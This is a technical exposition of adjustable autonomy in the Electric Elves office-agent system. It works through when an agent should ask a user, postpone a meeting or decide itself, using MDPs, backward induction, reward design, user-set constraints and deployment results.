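This is about minute 15 on the handheld and minute 39 at the desk. A user at the desk stays silent that long in only about one case in 2,600, so the option to postpone is worth almost nothing there. Postponing also helps little with a very slow user. If replies took four hours on average, a delay would gain at most about 1.6, because the user would probably not reply in the extra time either. Scerri and colleagues' graph shows the same pattern, with a delay most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

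Their calculations for Electric Elves suggest that this middle range can be narrow. They compared HA with HDA, the same strategy with a delay before the agent decides, for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. The delay raised expected utility in only one of the six cases, a small meeting with the user in the office, and only from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it reduced expected utility from 14.6 to 7.7. A also had an expected utility of 14.6 in that case, so Friday gained nothing by asking.

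### How many delays?

If one delay helps, a second might too. According to Lemma 3, for any number K, there are wait costs, response rates and decision qualities for which the best strategy contains exactly K delays, so no fixed number of delays is best in every case.

In the running example, with the user on the handheld, the first 15-minute delay gains 4.9 at minute 15. A second delay right after it would gain only 4.1, because the wait cost is now growing more slowly and there is less to save. Another delay becomes more attractive later, as the wait cost accelerates again. If each delay had a cost of 2, Friday should keep postponing the meeting about every 15 minutes for as long as the user stayed silent. This closely resembles the case in which Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times.

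A constant penalty for each delay is unrealistic because, as Scerri and colleagues note, people find a third postponement much more annoying than a first. Suppose instead that the first delay has a penalty of 2 and that the penalty doubles with each further delay. No single delay in this example gains more than about 5.2, so Friday should postpone at most twice, since a third delay would have a penalty of 8. If the first K delays had a penalty of 2 and all later ones a penalty of 10, the best strategy would allow exactly K delays. The number of delays is also limited because they become worthless once the wait cost stops growing.

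None of the three lemmas picks out one strategy for every situation, but a designer who knows roughly how fast people reply and how costs grow can use them to rule out many strategies before the agent starts operating. For example, if the condition in Lemma 1 always holds, the designer can ignore strategies that end with the user in control.

### Strategies for larger groups

These examples involve one user and one agent, but an agent may be able to ask several people. To test whether longer strategies are useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 entities and found the best strategy for each group. Each entity had a random but constant response rate and decision quality. Each group also included an agent that could decide instantly, though less well than anyone else. The length of a delay and the penalty for using one were random too. The penalty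 for waiting always grew exponentially, at a rate that varied from group to group.

When the wait cost grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, which gave control to the entity with the highest decision quality and left it there. When the cost grew quickly, most had two steps: that entity got a brief chance to reply, and then the agent decided. At growth rates in between, the length varied much more, and the best strategies often contained several transfers and several delays, though usually fewer than eight steps in total. Overall, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

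An extension of the stopping rule explains why several transfers can be useful. Let V be the expected utility of continuing from the present moment, not counting the waiting that has already happened. If entity i has control, it replies at rate h_i, and its reply replaces V with a decision of quality Q_i. At each moment, the agent should therefore give control to the entity with the largest value of

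h_i · (Q_i − V)

Suppose that Friday can also ask a colleague, whose decisions are worth 30 and who replies after ten minutes on average. While V is above 27, the user on the handheld is the better person to ask, because their decision is worth 45. V falls as the wait cost accelerates. Once V is below 27, the colleague's faster reply matters more, and Friday should transfer control to the colleague before eventually deciding itself. This assumes that the agent asks one entity at a time, as in Scerri and colleagues' model.

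The experiment supports their claim that longer strategies are useful beyond Electric Elves, but the 70% figure depends on the random groups they generated. They don't report the distributions they drew the response rates, decision qualities and prices from, and a different mix of slow and fast wait costs would have produced a different percentage. Every group also had exponential wait costs, which favour taking control back. With linear costs and constant response rates, the stopping rule gives no reason for a second transfer between a user and an agent, so an experiment with such costs would probably have found far more single-step strategies.

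## Writing the choice as an MDP and solving it

The stopping rule and the three lemmas help a designer discard poor strategies, but they don't identify the best one. To find it, Scerri and colleagues translated the problem into an MDP, which a standard algorithm can solve. The MDP uses the same inputs as the strategy formulas, but the algorithm works out the best next action for every situation the agent could be in, rather than evaluating each plan from beginning to end.

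### States, actions and rewards

A state in this MDP records who has control of the decision, any reply so far, and the time. Time moves in steps from zero to a deadline, after which the wait cost stops growing. The process ends when somebody makes the decision or the deadline arrives. Until then, the agent can do any of the following:

| Action | Effect on the state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The user gets control and one step passes, during which the user may reply | Minus the wait cost of that step, plus Q_H if the user replies |
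| Wait | Control stays where it is and one step passes, during which whoever has control may reply | The same |
| Delay | The clock goes back by d at once, and nobody can reply in the meantime | −c |
| Act | The agent decides at once | Q_A |

Asking anyone else works the same way as asking the user. The last row uses the strategy formulas' assumption that the agent needs no time to decide.

A step from time t₁ to time t₂ has a wait cost of W(t₂) − W(t₁), so a decision at time t has a total wait cost of W(t) − W(0). A delay needs no separate formula because it sets the clock back, which lowers the wait costs of the following steps. These add up to the same total as in the formula for a decision after a delay.

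Scerri and colleagues' table of rewards has the wrong signs. It lists the wait cost of a step and the penalty for a delay as positive numbers, so an agent that maximized these rewards would gain utility by keeping colleagues waiting. The more detailed reward function later in their article subtracts both, so the signs in the table are almost certainly a mistake. The table also lists no reward for reaching the deadline without a decision. In the formula for strategy H, the user still replies eventually. If the same is true in the running example, the state at the deadline is worth 45.

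### The chance of a reply in the next step

The MDP needs a probability that the user replies during each step. For a step from t₁ to t₂, Scerri and colleagues use the integral of the reply density f(t) over the step, which equals S(t₁) − S(t₂). This is the right probability for somebody who is predicting, at the moment of asking, when the reply will come. But an agent that has reached t₁ without a reply already knows that the user didn't answer earlier. It needs the probability of a reply given silence so far:

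p = [S(t₁) − S(t₂)] / S(t₁)

If the response rate h is constant, this is 1 − exp(−h · (t₂ − t₁)), which is the same for every step of the same length. For ten-minute steps, it is 0.1535 on the handheld and 0.8647 at the desk. The unconditional probabilities start at the same values and then shrink:

| Step | Handheld, unconditional | Handheld, given silence | Desk, unconditional | Desk, given silence |
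|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | 15.4% | 15.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 13.0% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 86.5% |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 11.0% | 15.4% | 1.6% | 86.5% |
| 30 to 40 minutes | 9.3% | 15.4% | 0.2% | 86.5% |

The strategy formulas can use f(t) directly because they cover every reply from the moment of asking. In an MDP, the agent reaches minute 20 only if the user was silent in the first two steps, and the transition probabilities of those steps already account for that silence. Using the unconditional probability for the third step counts it twice.

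On the handheld, this mistake would make Friday act at minute 30 instead of minute 40 and lose about 0.7 of expected utility. At the desk, Friday would estimate a 1.6% chance of a reply in the next ten minutes, so it would stop waiting at minute 20 and take a decision worth 15 when waiting was worth 43. Few users at the desk stay silent that long, so the average loss is only about 0.5, but Friday would choose badly whenever one did.

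The integral also depends on the time on the clock rather than the time since the agent asked. If Friday first asked a user on the handheld at minute 30, the chance of a reply within ten minutes would be 9.3%, although the user had only just received the question. Delaying the meeting by 20 minutes at minute 20 would raise the chance from 11.0% to 15.4%, although postponing a meeting shouldn't make people check their handhelds. The conditional probability removes both problems if the response rate is constant, but with any other response-time distribution the agent must also track the time since it asked.

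### Solving the handheld case backwards

Suppose that Friday can ask, wait or act every ten minutes, but can't delay the meeting, and that the user is on the handheld. Once Friday has asked, its states differ only in the time, and the Bellman equation is

V(t) = max { 15, −[W(t + 10) − W(t)] + 0.1535 · 45 + 0.8465 · V(t + 10) }

Friday can either act or wait ten minutes. Waiting gets the user's decision with probability 0.1535 and otherwise leads to the next state. V(t) depends only on a later value, so Friday can use backward induction, which starts at the deadline and works backwards, calculating each value once. Boyan and Littman point out in *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs* (2000) that an MDP with discrete time in its state has no cycles, so a single backward sweep solves it.

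At minute 80, the next ten minutes would cost 512, so Friday should act, and V(80) is 15. The same is true at minutes 70, 60 and 50. The value of the deadline state therefore has no effect on the result, and 0 would have done as well as 45. At minute 40, waiting is worth −9.38 + 6.91 + 12.70, or 10.2, which is still less than 15. At minute 30 the next step costs only 3.45, so waiting is worth 16.2 and becomes the better choice. The rest follows in the same way:

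| Minute | Cost of the next ten minutes | Value of asking or waiting | Value of acting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 26.0 | 15 | Ask |
| 10 | 0.47 | 22.8 | 15 | Wait |
| 20 | 1.27 | 19.3 | 15 | Wait |
| 30 | 3.45 | 16.2 | 15 | Wait |
| 40 | 9.38 | 10.2 | 15 | Act |
| 50 | 25.5 | −5.9 | 15 | Act |

Friday should ask at the start, wait until minute 40 and then decide for itself. The stopping rule gave 39 minutes. Unlike the two-state MDP at the beginning, this one allows a policy that waits at first and acts later, because its state includes the time. In their lecture notes on MDPs, Bagnell and Boots generally advise making the policy depend on the time when a problem ends at a fixed time.

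We can safely calculate V(30) from V(40) without considering how Friday got to minute 40. The lecture notes *Overview of MDP Models* justify this with the principle of optimality. From any state that the best policy might reach, the rest of that policy must be the best one for the remaining problem, since otherwise we could improve the whole policy by replacing that part with something better. Backward induction therefore never has to compare complete plans. Its work grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with their length.

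The same procedure can lead Friday to delay a question. Suppose the user knows no more than Friday does for the first 20 minutes, so a reply in that time is worth only 15. Asking at once has an expected utility of 17.5, because Friday may get that poor answer and settle the matter too early. Waiting until minute 20 to ask raises the expected utility to 18.7. Scerri and colleagues included the wait action partly for this reason.

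### How long should a step be?

The starting value of 26.0 is slightly lower than the continuous-time result, which is 26.4 if we also leave out the initial cost W(0). Nearly all of the gap comes from charging the full cost of a ten-minute step even when the user replies in the first minute of that step. With one-minute steps, the gap falls below 0.05 and Friday acts at minute 39.

Coarse steps can also produce the wrong policy. If the wait cost stops growing at 60 minutes instead of 90, the best plan is to leave the decision with the user permanently. The stopping rule missed this plan, and backward induction finds it with one-minute steps but not with ten-minute steps. The ten-minute steps overstate the wait cost, which lowers the computed value of waiting at minute 40 from about 17 to 14, so Friday acts. Halving the step and checking that the policy stays roughly the same is a sensible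 precaution.

Boyan and Littman developed a method that treats time as continuous instead of dividing it into steps. For each state, it stores the value as a function of time made of straight-line segments. They tested it on telescope scheduling, where the program must choose which of up to 100 targets to observe during a 13-hour night. Dividing the night into steps of 0.01 hours gave an MDP with 131,300 states, which took 154 seconds to solve on a computer of the time, while their method took 18 seconds.

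But the method is exact only if the rewards consist of straight-line segments and each action has a finite set of possible durations. An exponential wait cost breaks the first condition, and a reply that can come at any moment breaks the second. Small time steps are simpler for Friday anyway, since 90 one-minute steps take very little computation.

### Adding a delay

Now let Friday postpone the meeting by 20 minutes at a price of 6. Both numbers are invented, and the length is a multiple of ten minutes so that the clock goes back by whole steps. Suppose first that Friday can do this only once. The state must then record whether it has used the delay. Let V₀ be the values in the table above, which apply when no delay is left, and V₁ the values when one is left. Besides acting and waiting, Friday now has a third option, with the value

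−6 + V₀(t − 20)

At minute 20, delaying the meeting is worth −6 + 26.0, or 20.0. Waiting and keeping the option to delay later is worth 19.9, so delaying is slightly better and Friday should do it. At minute 10 it should still wait, because the user may reply in the next ten minutes, and the team would then avoid the delay penalty. The complete plan is to ask at the start, delay the meeting at minute 20, and decide without the user at minute 60, when the clock for the waiting penalty first reaches 40.

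This option raises the starting value from 26.0 to 26.5. The gain is small because a delay at minute 20 is worth only 0.7 more than continuing without one, and in 28% of cases the user has already replied by then, so Friday doesn't need the delay.

If Friday can delay as often as it likes at the same price, a single backward sweep no longer works. The delay leads from minute 20 back to minute 0, so V(20) depends on V(0), which itself depends on V(20). In a problem this small, we can solve the equation directly. If Friday delays whenever the clock reaches 20, then V(20) = V(0) − 6, and substituting this into the equations for minutes 10 and 0 gives

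V(0) = 7.89 + 0.7165 · V(0)

so V(0) is 27.8. In a larger problem, a program would repeat the sweep until the values stopped changing, which is called value iteration. Allowing one more delay at a time shows how it converges. The starting value is 26.5 with one delay, 26.9 with two, 27.2 with three and 27.4 with four.

With unlimited delays, the best policy is to postpone the meeting every 20 minutes for as long as the user is silent, and never to act. Friday would postpone 2.5 times on average, but ten or more times in about 4% of cases. This happens because the penalty for delaying stays constant, as it did with the repeated 15-minute delays.

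If later delays are to carry a larger penalty, the state has to include a count of delays. Otherwise the first delay and the third would be the same action in the same state, and an MDP can't give them different rewards. The count also lets Friday solve the MDP in a single sweep again. Because the number of delays left never goes up, Friday can calculate all the values with none left, then those with one left, and so on.

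If the second delay carried a penalty of 12 in this example, Friday would never use it, because no single 20-minute delay gains more than 6.7, and the starting value would stay at 26.5. Scerri and colleagues' implementation counted delays this way and allowed at most three.

### What a policy adds to a strategy

Every policy so far has been equivalent to a strategy, a sequence of actions Friday could write down in advance, because only the time changes until the user replies. The table above gives H(40)A, and the version with one delay gives HDHA, with the delay at minute 20 and the agent's decision at minute 60. Policies and strategies differ when something besides the time can change.

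Suppose a user on the handheld has a 20% chance of returning to the desk during each ten-minute step, and stays there after returning. Friday can see where the user is, and delays are not available. The state now includes the user's location, and backward induction gives a different time for taking control back at each location. Friday should act at minute 40 if the user is still on the handheld, but wait until minute 60 if the user has returned to the desk.

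This policy is worth 35.1. Of the fixed strategies, the best is H(50)A at 34.1, just ahead of H(40)A at 34.0. At minute 40, 28% of users haven't replied, and about a quarter of those are at the desk. For them, waiting is worth 31.6, about twice as much as acting, but a fixed strategy has to treat both groups alike. The advantage of the policy is only 1.0 because most users have replied before the difference matters. (Most of the increase from 26.0 has nothing to do with the policy, since any strategy benefits when users come back to their desks.)

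According to the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, a sequence of actions is a sufficient plan only when the results of those actions are predictable. Otherwise the plan must use feedback, which means choosing each action according to the current state. For example, in Boyan and Littman's other test problem, a commute from San Francisco to a NASA research center, a driver in heavy traffic has to choose between driving all the way and going to a nearby station. The station is better when the next train leaves soon, but not so soon that the driver is likely to miss it. A fixed plan can't make this choice well because the driver can't know in advance when they will reach that point.

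Scerri and colleagues describe a policy as a combination of many strategies, in which the user's situation determines which one the agent follows. According to a standard result that *Overview of MDP Models* takes from Puterman's textbook on MDPs, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and makes no random choices. An agent therefore gains nothing by remembering more than the state contains, as long as the state contains everything relevant.

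### What the Markov assumption demands

That condition is the Markov property, and the designer has to choose a state that meets it.

For Friday, the most important thing to include in the state is often the time since it asked. This doesn't matter if the response rate is constant, but if Friday considers the user equally likely to be at the desk or on the handheld, the chance of a reply falls as the silence goes on. It is 51% in the first ten minutes, 25% in the next ten and 17% in the ten after that. At minute 20, the chance of a reply in the next ten minutes is therefore 17% if Friday asked at the start and 51% if it has only just asked, but a state that contains only the clock time is the same in both cases.

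If Friday always asks at minute 0 and never delays the meeting, the clock time and the time since asking are the same, so the state needs only one of them. If Friday can ask later or delay the meeting, the state needs both, because a delay sets back the clock used to calculate the wait cost but leaves the question pending with the user.

The same applies to questions the agent has passed on to someone else. In Scerri and colleagues' transition probabilities, only the person who has control can reply. If Friday asks the user, gives up after 20 minutes and asks a colleague, the model leaves out the possibility that the user still answers. The state would have to record everyone who still has the question to include that possibility.

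With enough history in the state, almost any process satisfies the Markov property, but each addition multiplies the number of states. With one-minute steps, the running example has 90 states before the deadline. Adding a second clock with 90 values raises this to 8,100, and adding a count of up to three delays raises it to 32,400. A computer can still handle that easily, but few offices have enough records to estimate the probability of a reply for every combination of location, waiting time and number of delays. A constant response rate may therefore be a better choice than a detailed model with badly estimated probabilities, even if it describes poorly how people answer questions.

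### When an MDP is unnecessary

Without delays or changes of location, the running example doesn't need an MDP, because the stopping rule gives the time to take back control in one line. A single fixed strategy, H(40)A, would do nearly as well in both places. It is the best policy on the handheld in ten-minute steps, and at the desk it loses less than 0.01 compared with waiting until minute 60.

A fixed timeout is much riskier when meetings differ. If the wait cost were 0.2 · exp(0.2t), as it might be for a larger meeting, H(40)A on the handheld would have an expected utility of about −304. Friday should then take control back after about 13 minutes, which would give an expected utility of 18.5. The stopping rule would still be enough, as long as Friday knew the wait cost before it asked.

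An MDP is worth the extra work when the situation can change during the wait in ways the agent can observe, or when the penalty for an action depends on what the agent has already done. Otherwise, a designer can solve the MDP once and program only the resulting strategy. Scerri and colleagues did much the same for the auctions in which their agents chose a presenter, replacing the MDP with three lines of code.

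## The Electric Elves model: rewards, limited sensing and user rules

The Electric Elves team kept the MDP for meetings, where users move around, each repeated delay annoys people more than the last, and one person's absence may matter a lot or hardly at all. But the MDP described so far needs Q_A, the quality of Friday's own decisions, as an input. Q_A is hard to supply in an office like this because it depends on where the user is and how soon the meeting starts, so it changes from minute to minute. Scerri and colleagues added information about the team's plans to the state so that the MDP could calculate Q_A itself.

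The state now includes the status of the joint activity, the team's original and current expectations of the user, and the agent's prediction of what the user will do. In the paper's example, the original plan was to meet at 3:00, the team now expects to meet at 3:15 because the user asked for a delay, and the agent, Friday, predicts that the user won't be there until 3:30. Only a delay changes the team's current expectation, and it does so by a known amount.

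### The reward function

With one user, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q_H · reply − λ₁ · f₁(shift) − λ₂₁ · f₂₁(time) − λ₂₂ · f₂₂(mismatch) + λ₃ · f₃(status) − λ₄ · f₄(a)

Here "reply" is 1 if the user has just answered and 0 otherwise. The shift is the gap between the original plan and the current one (15 minutes in the example), and the mismatch is the gap between the current plan and the agent's forecast (also 15 minutes). The designer chooses each weight λ. If the agent can ask several people, the formula includes a term like the first one for each of them, but only one person's answer ever counts.

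| Term | What it represents in a meeting | Ingredient of the utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Q_H · reply | The user answers the question | Decision quality of the user |
| f₁ | The meeting has moved from its original time | Penalty for a delay, c |
| f₂₁ | The others still have no decision | Wait cost |
| f₂₂ | The others expect the user at the wrong time | Decision quality of the agent |
| f₃ | The meeting takes place, with or without the user | Decision quality of the agent |
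| f₄ | Friday sends the user a message | None |

The printed formula has a plus sign before the last term, but f₄ is a cost, so the sign should be a minus.

As in the simpler MDP, f₂₁ in the formula must be the wait cost of a single step. The program must also subtract the penalty for a delay only once, to match the utility model. The shift stays at 15 minutes for the rest of the episode, so if the program subtracted a penalty of 2 every minute, the penalty for a single delay would add up to 60 after half an hour.

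The strategy formulas have no separate term for the meeting's success because their decision qualities already include it. The MDP needs a separate term because Friday has to compare different announcements, and a meeting that goes ahead without the user is worth more than one that doesn't happen.

### The meeting MDP

For each meeting, Friday used an MDP with 2,800 states, most of which came from dividing time into very small steps. Each state included the time relative to the meeting, the original meeting time, the user's location, any reply from the user, and the meeting's status. The reward function was simpler because all of the team's expectations concerned time.

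The penalty for a delay depends on how many times the meeting has already moved, how many people are attending, how long the delay is, and how far off the original meeting time is. Any delay after the third has an infinite penalty, which sets the limit of three delays.

Scerri and colleagues merged the wait cost and the mismatch cost into a single function of how late the user arrives, because both represent the user's colleagues waiting in a meeting room. The merged cost is zero if the user arrives on time or early. This differs slightly from the wait cost in the strategy formulas, which starts to grow as soon as Friday asks. In the meeting MDP, a question left open before the scheduled start adds a cost only if the user then turns out to be late.

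The success term has two parts, the value of the meeting itself and the value the user adds. The team receives both if the user attends, only the first if the meeting goes ahead without the user, and neither if the meeting doesn't take place. In the deployed system, the weight on delays was 2, the weight on waiting was 1, and a meeting without the user had a value of 0.25.

The same reward function covers the auction for a presentation slot. The shift is always zero because the agent doesn't delay the research meeting. The status records how good the best bid is and how far it exceeds the second best. The auctioneer agent's decision quality therefore rises as bids come in, and is highest when everyone has bid and one person clearly stands out.

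### Location in place of intention

Friday can't observe whether its user intends to go to a meeting, so the state in the meeting MDP includes the user's location instead of a separate forecast by the agent. A user who is away from the department shortly before the meeting probably won't be on time and may not come at all.

The MDP includes the probability that a user will move from one location to another, such as from the office to the meeting room, in a given interval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user in the office has a 40% chance of reaching the meeting room in any five-minute step. Ten minutes before the meeting, Friday can calculate that the user has a 64% chance of arriving on time, a 28% chance of arriving up to 15 minutes late, and an 8% chance of arriving later than that. If the user is still in the office when the meeting is due to start, the chance of being on time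 is zero, and the chance of being more than 15 minutes late has risen to 22%. The forecast therefore gets worse the longer the user stays in the office, even though the chance of arriving in each step is still 40%.

The user's location also affects how quickly they reply and how Friday asks, so a change of location can change the best action.

This approach cannot distinguish between people who are in the same place but have very different intentions. One user in the office may be putting on a coat, while another has forgotten about the meeting. The state is the same in both cases, so the policy must give the same action. The MDP also treats the reported location as correct, although GPS and infrared signals can be wrong or out of date. A model that treats the user's state as hidden can represent both kinds of uncertainty, but it is much harder to solve.

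### Calculating the agent's decision quality

In the running example, Q_A was 15 because Friday was right 65% of the time and every correct announcement was worth the same. The meeting MDP distinguishes more outcomes. For each decision Friday could make, it adds up the rewards for each possible arrival time, weighted by the probability of that time.

Suppose a meeting is worth 10 to the team without the user and 50 with the user. If the others expect the user at the wrong time, they lose 2 for every minute they wait, and they start without the user after 15 minutes. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes has a penalty of 2. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the user arrives on time, exactly 15 minutes late, or not at all, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% if the user is in the office.

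If Friday announces that the user will attend, the expected utility is

0.4 · 50 + 0.3 · (50 − 30) + 0.3 · (10 − 30) = 20

If it announces that the user won't attend, the others start at once and use the time for something else, which is worth 10 whether or not the user turns up. If it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, a user who would have been late is now on time, and the expected utility is

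0.7 · 50 + 0.3 · (10 − 30) − 2 = 27

Postponing is the best of the three, so Friday's decision quality for a user in the office is 27. At other locations, both the quality and the best decision are different:

| Location | On time, late, absent | "Will attend" | "Won't attend" | Postpone | Reply from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the meeting room | 95%, 5%, 0% | 48.5 | 10 | 48 | 49.9 |
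| In the office | 40%, 30%, 30% | 20 | 10 | 27 | 37.4 |
| Away from the department | 5%, 15%, 80% | −10.5 | 10 | −8 | 17.7 |

The last column assumes that the user knows when they will arrive and tells Friday, which then makes the right announcement. The benefit of a reply is the difference between the value in this column and the value of the best of Friday's own decisions. It is 1.4 near the meeting room, where Friday can be fairly sure that the user will attend, but 10.4 in the office and 7.7 away from the department.

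The model still needs arrival probabilities and rewards, although it doesn't need an estimate of how often Friday is right. These are easier to obtain than Q_A, because an office can record when people arrive at meetings. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the system could already learn some of these probabilities, including the probability that a user would be on time.

### If the user's answer is wrong

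The meeting MDP assumes that the user's replies are correct. If the user asks for a 15-minute delay, the MDP treats the user as certain to be there at the new time.

People are often too optimistic about whether they will be on time. Suppose that half of the office users who are going to be 15 minutes late tell Friday that they will be on time. A reply is then worth 33.2 instead of 37.4, and the benefit of asking falls from 10.4 to 6.2. An agent that assumes every answer is correct still calculates 10.4, so it asks too often and waits too long.

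Later work gives some evidence that this matters outside the office. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites simulations of disaster response in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and concludes that such a team should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. The Electric Elves assumption is probably less dangerous, since users know more about their own plans than about a simulated disaster, and a wrong answer usually wastes only a few minutes.

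### The cost of interrupting the user

The interruption cost f₄ depends on how Friday contacts the user. It is higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation. Friday incurs this cost when it asks the user, but not while it waits for the answer.

Asking always incurs a cost, but the team benefits only if the user replies. In the example above, a user in the office has a 63% chance of answering within five minutes, so leaving a question open that long has an expected gain of 0.63 · 10.4, or about 6.6. A user away from the department has only an 8% chance of answering the handheld in that time, and the expected gain is about 0.6. Both figures leave out the wait cost and any changes during the five minutes. If a dialog box had a cost of 1 and a message to the handheld a cost of 3, Friday should ask the user in the office but not the one who is away, unless it could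 leave the question open for much longer.

### Rules that users can set

If the probabilities and rewards are right, the MDP gives the best policy. But users often know things about themselves that the designer doesn't, such as that they always answer when they are at their desk. Few people could express this as a transition probability. An agent could learn it from experience, but it might make many mistakes first. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users add rules, which they call constraints.

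The rules first appeared in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001), a paper about safety that introduced four types of rule a person can impose on an MDP. It responded to *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which started from Isaac Asimov's principle that a robot must put protecting humans above obeying them. Weld and Etzioni had asked how an agent could avoid harming people and how to define harm formally. The rules don't require a formal definition of harm, because the user lists what the agent must or must not do.

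| Type of rule | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent never enters the state | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | The agent never takes the action in that state | Anything except asking, if the user is in the office when the meeting starts |
| Required state | The agent reaches the state sooner or later | The others know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent takes the action in that state sooner or later | Asking the user before the meeting |

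The examples of forbidden states and actions resemble rules that Electric Elves users set, and the other two examples are invented. Some users didn't want meetings moved into their lunch hour. Others wanted to make certain decisions themselves, and could do so by forbidding every action except asking. Users entered a rule by choosing values for parts of the state, such as the location or the time before the meeting.

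If a rule forbids a state, the probability of ever reaching that state under the policy must be zero, and if a rule requires a state, that probability must be one. Rules about actions are defined the same way, but they apply to taking a particular action in a particular state.

### How the algorithm applies the rules

Ordinary value iteration gives each state a single number, its expected utility. With rules, the value of a state has three parts, F, N and U. To calculate them for an action a in state s, the algorithm looks at every state that a might lead to:

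- F is true if a rule forbids s, or forbids a in s, or if F is true for any of the possible next states.
- N is the set of requirements that s or a meets directly, together with those that appear in the N of every possible next state.
- U is the expected utility, which the algorithm calculates as usual from the Bellman equation.

The algorithm then picks the best action by comparing these parts in order. An action for which F is false always beats one for which F is true. If F is the same for both, an action that meets all of the other's requirements and at least one more is better. The algorithm compares expected utility only if F and N are the same for both.

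Because F depends on the next states, a prohibition can spread backward to earlier states and actions. If every action in a state could break a rule, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it.

In a small case that uses the running example's values, a meeting starts at 11:45, and Friday must settle by then whether the user is coming. The user is at the desk and has set two rules. The meeting must never move to noon, and Friday must not announce at 11:45 whether the user is coming unless the user has answered. At 11:40, Friday can either ask the user or make the announcement itself. At 11:45, if the user hasn't replied, it can only make the announcement or postpone the meeting by 15 minutes.

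Both options at 11:45 break a rule, so the state in which the user is still silent at 11:45 becomes forbidden. There is a 37% chance that asking at 11:40 leads there. The comparison at 11:40 is therefore:

| Action at 11:40 | Could it break a prohibition? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then announce at 11:45 if there is no reply | Yes | about 34 |
| Announce at once | No | 15 |

Friday announces at once. The user presumably wanted more control over the decision, but together the two rules stop Friday from ever asking and lower expected utility by about 19. The result would be the same if the chance of silence were 1% instead of 37%, because the algorithm checks only whether a violation is possible.

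Suppose the user notices this and adds a requirement that Friday ask before the meeting. Asking now meets this requirement and announcing does not, but asking could still break a prohibition. Prohibitions come first, so Friday still announces at once. It can detect from the values that it can't satisfy all the rules, and tell the user that they conflict. Scerri and colleagues point out that a designer could instead put requirements first by changing the order of comparison.

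The ban on a fourth delay is an infinite penalty, so it belongs to the expected utility, which comes last in the order. If a fourth delay were the only way to meet a user's requirement, the algorithm would choose it. A designer who wants the ban to hold in every case should write it as a forbidden action.

Because the rules take priority over utility, the algorithm can first discard the actions that violate them and then run ordinary value iteration on the remaining actions. The work per sweep grows only linearly with the number of rules.

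### What the guarantee covers

Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if F is false in its starting state. If F is true, the agent might break one. They also sketched a proof that the agent is certain to meet all requirements if and only if all of them are in N.

The result for requirements may not hold if the agent can return to the same state. Suppose it must eventually ask the user, and can either ask now or wait and face the same choice again. By the published formula, waiting also counts as meeting the requirement, because the agent could still ask next time. If waiting has no penalty, the two actions have equal value, and the agent might wait forever. Scerri and colleagues note that such cycles can also allow a policy that is certain to meet a requirement eventually but has no limit on how long it takes,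 which they chose to count as a failure. The meeting MDP should avoid both problems, because every step either advances the clock or adds to the number of delays, so the same state can't occur twice.

Both results depend on which transitions the model treats as possible, not on their exact probabilities. If the true chance of silence in the small case were 60% instead of 37%, the utilities would be wrong but the guarantee would still hold. If the model gave a probability of zero to something that can happen, the guarantee could fail. For example, in the general model only Friday's own delays move the meeting, so the rule about lunch stops Friday from moving it to noon but doesn't stop a colleague from doing so.

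If a designer gave every conceivable transition a small positive probability to be safe, almost every action might lead to a forbidden state. F would then be true nearly everywhere, and the prohibitions would no longer help Friday choose between actions.

The guarantee also assumes that Friday identifies its state correctly. If a user has forbidden it to act alone while they are in the office, and the sensors place the user outside the building when they are at their desk, Friday may announce that they aren't coming. This action breaks the user's rule, even though the policy followed the rule for the state that Friday recorded.

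## What the deployment and the policy experiments showed

After the MDP replaced the decision trees, Friday used it to make many thousands of decisions about when to ask, postpone or act alone. Ten people in Scerri and colleagues' research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. Five to ten Fridays usually ran at a time, day and night, with temporary ones for visitors.

### Seven months in the office

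The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in this period. Some users had fewer than 20 and others more than 250, so a few people account for much of the total. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, though this figure includes regular meetings that somebody cancelled, for example because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. A meeting that moved several times counts only once.

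Scerri and colleagues take this split as a sign that the office needed adjustable autonomy, since both the agents and the people intervened often. The split is little evidence of how good the decisions were, because they don't report how many of Friday's delays the users would have chosen themselves.

The group also held seven auctions for the presentation slot at its research meeting. The auctioneer agent chose the presenter in five, and people chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One auction closed with only four bids from nine users, and in another the winner had bid as willing but not capable of presenting.

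People's habits changed too. They rarely emailed about delays, because the Fridays passed on the news, and they often looked for colleagues on a web page where the agents posted everyone's location. They ordered so many lunches through Friday that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. This was probably good for the meetings, but it complicates the model, because the MDP's arrival probabilities describe how users behave, and decisions made with the MDP had started to change that behavior.

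### How much the absence of disasters proves

With the MDP, Friday did not repeat any of the serious errors it had made with the decision trees. Scerri and colleagues call this the most emphatic evidence for the MDP. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Scerri and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the MDP compares plans, which makes Friday ask before a damaging cancellation and prefer one long delay to many short ones.

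Luck is probably not the explanation. Three of the four errors that the team described involved meetings. If the decision trees had made those three errors in 700 meetings, and the MDP was just as likely to make such an error, it would have had only about a 5% chance of making none in another 700. The trees probably handled fewer meetings than that, which would make the chance even smaller.

Having no errors in 700 meetings is still consistent with a true error rate of about one in 230, using the usual 95% limit and assuming the meetings are independent. This group had about 100 meetings a month, so that rate would mean a serious error every two or three months.

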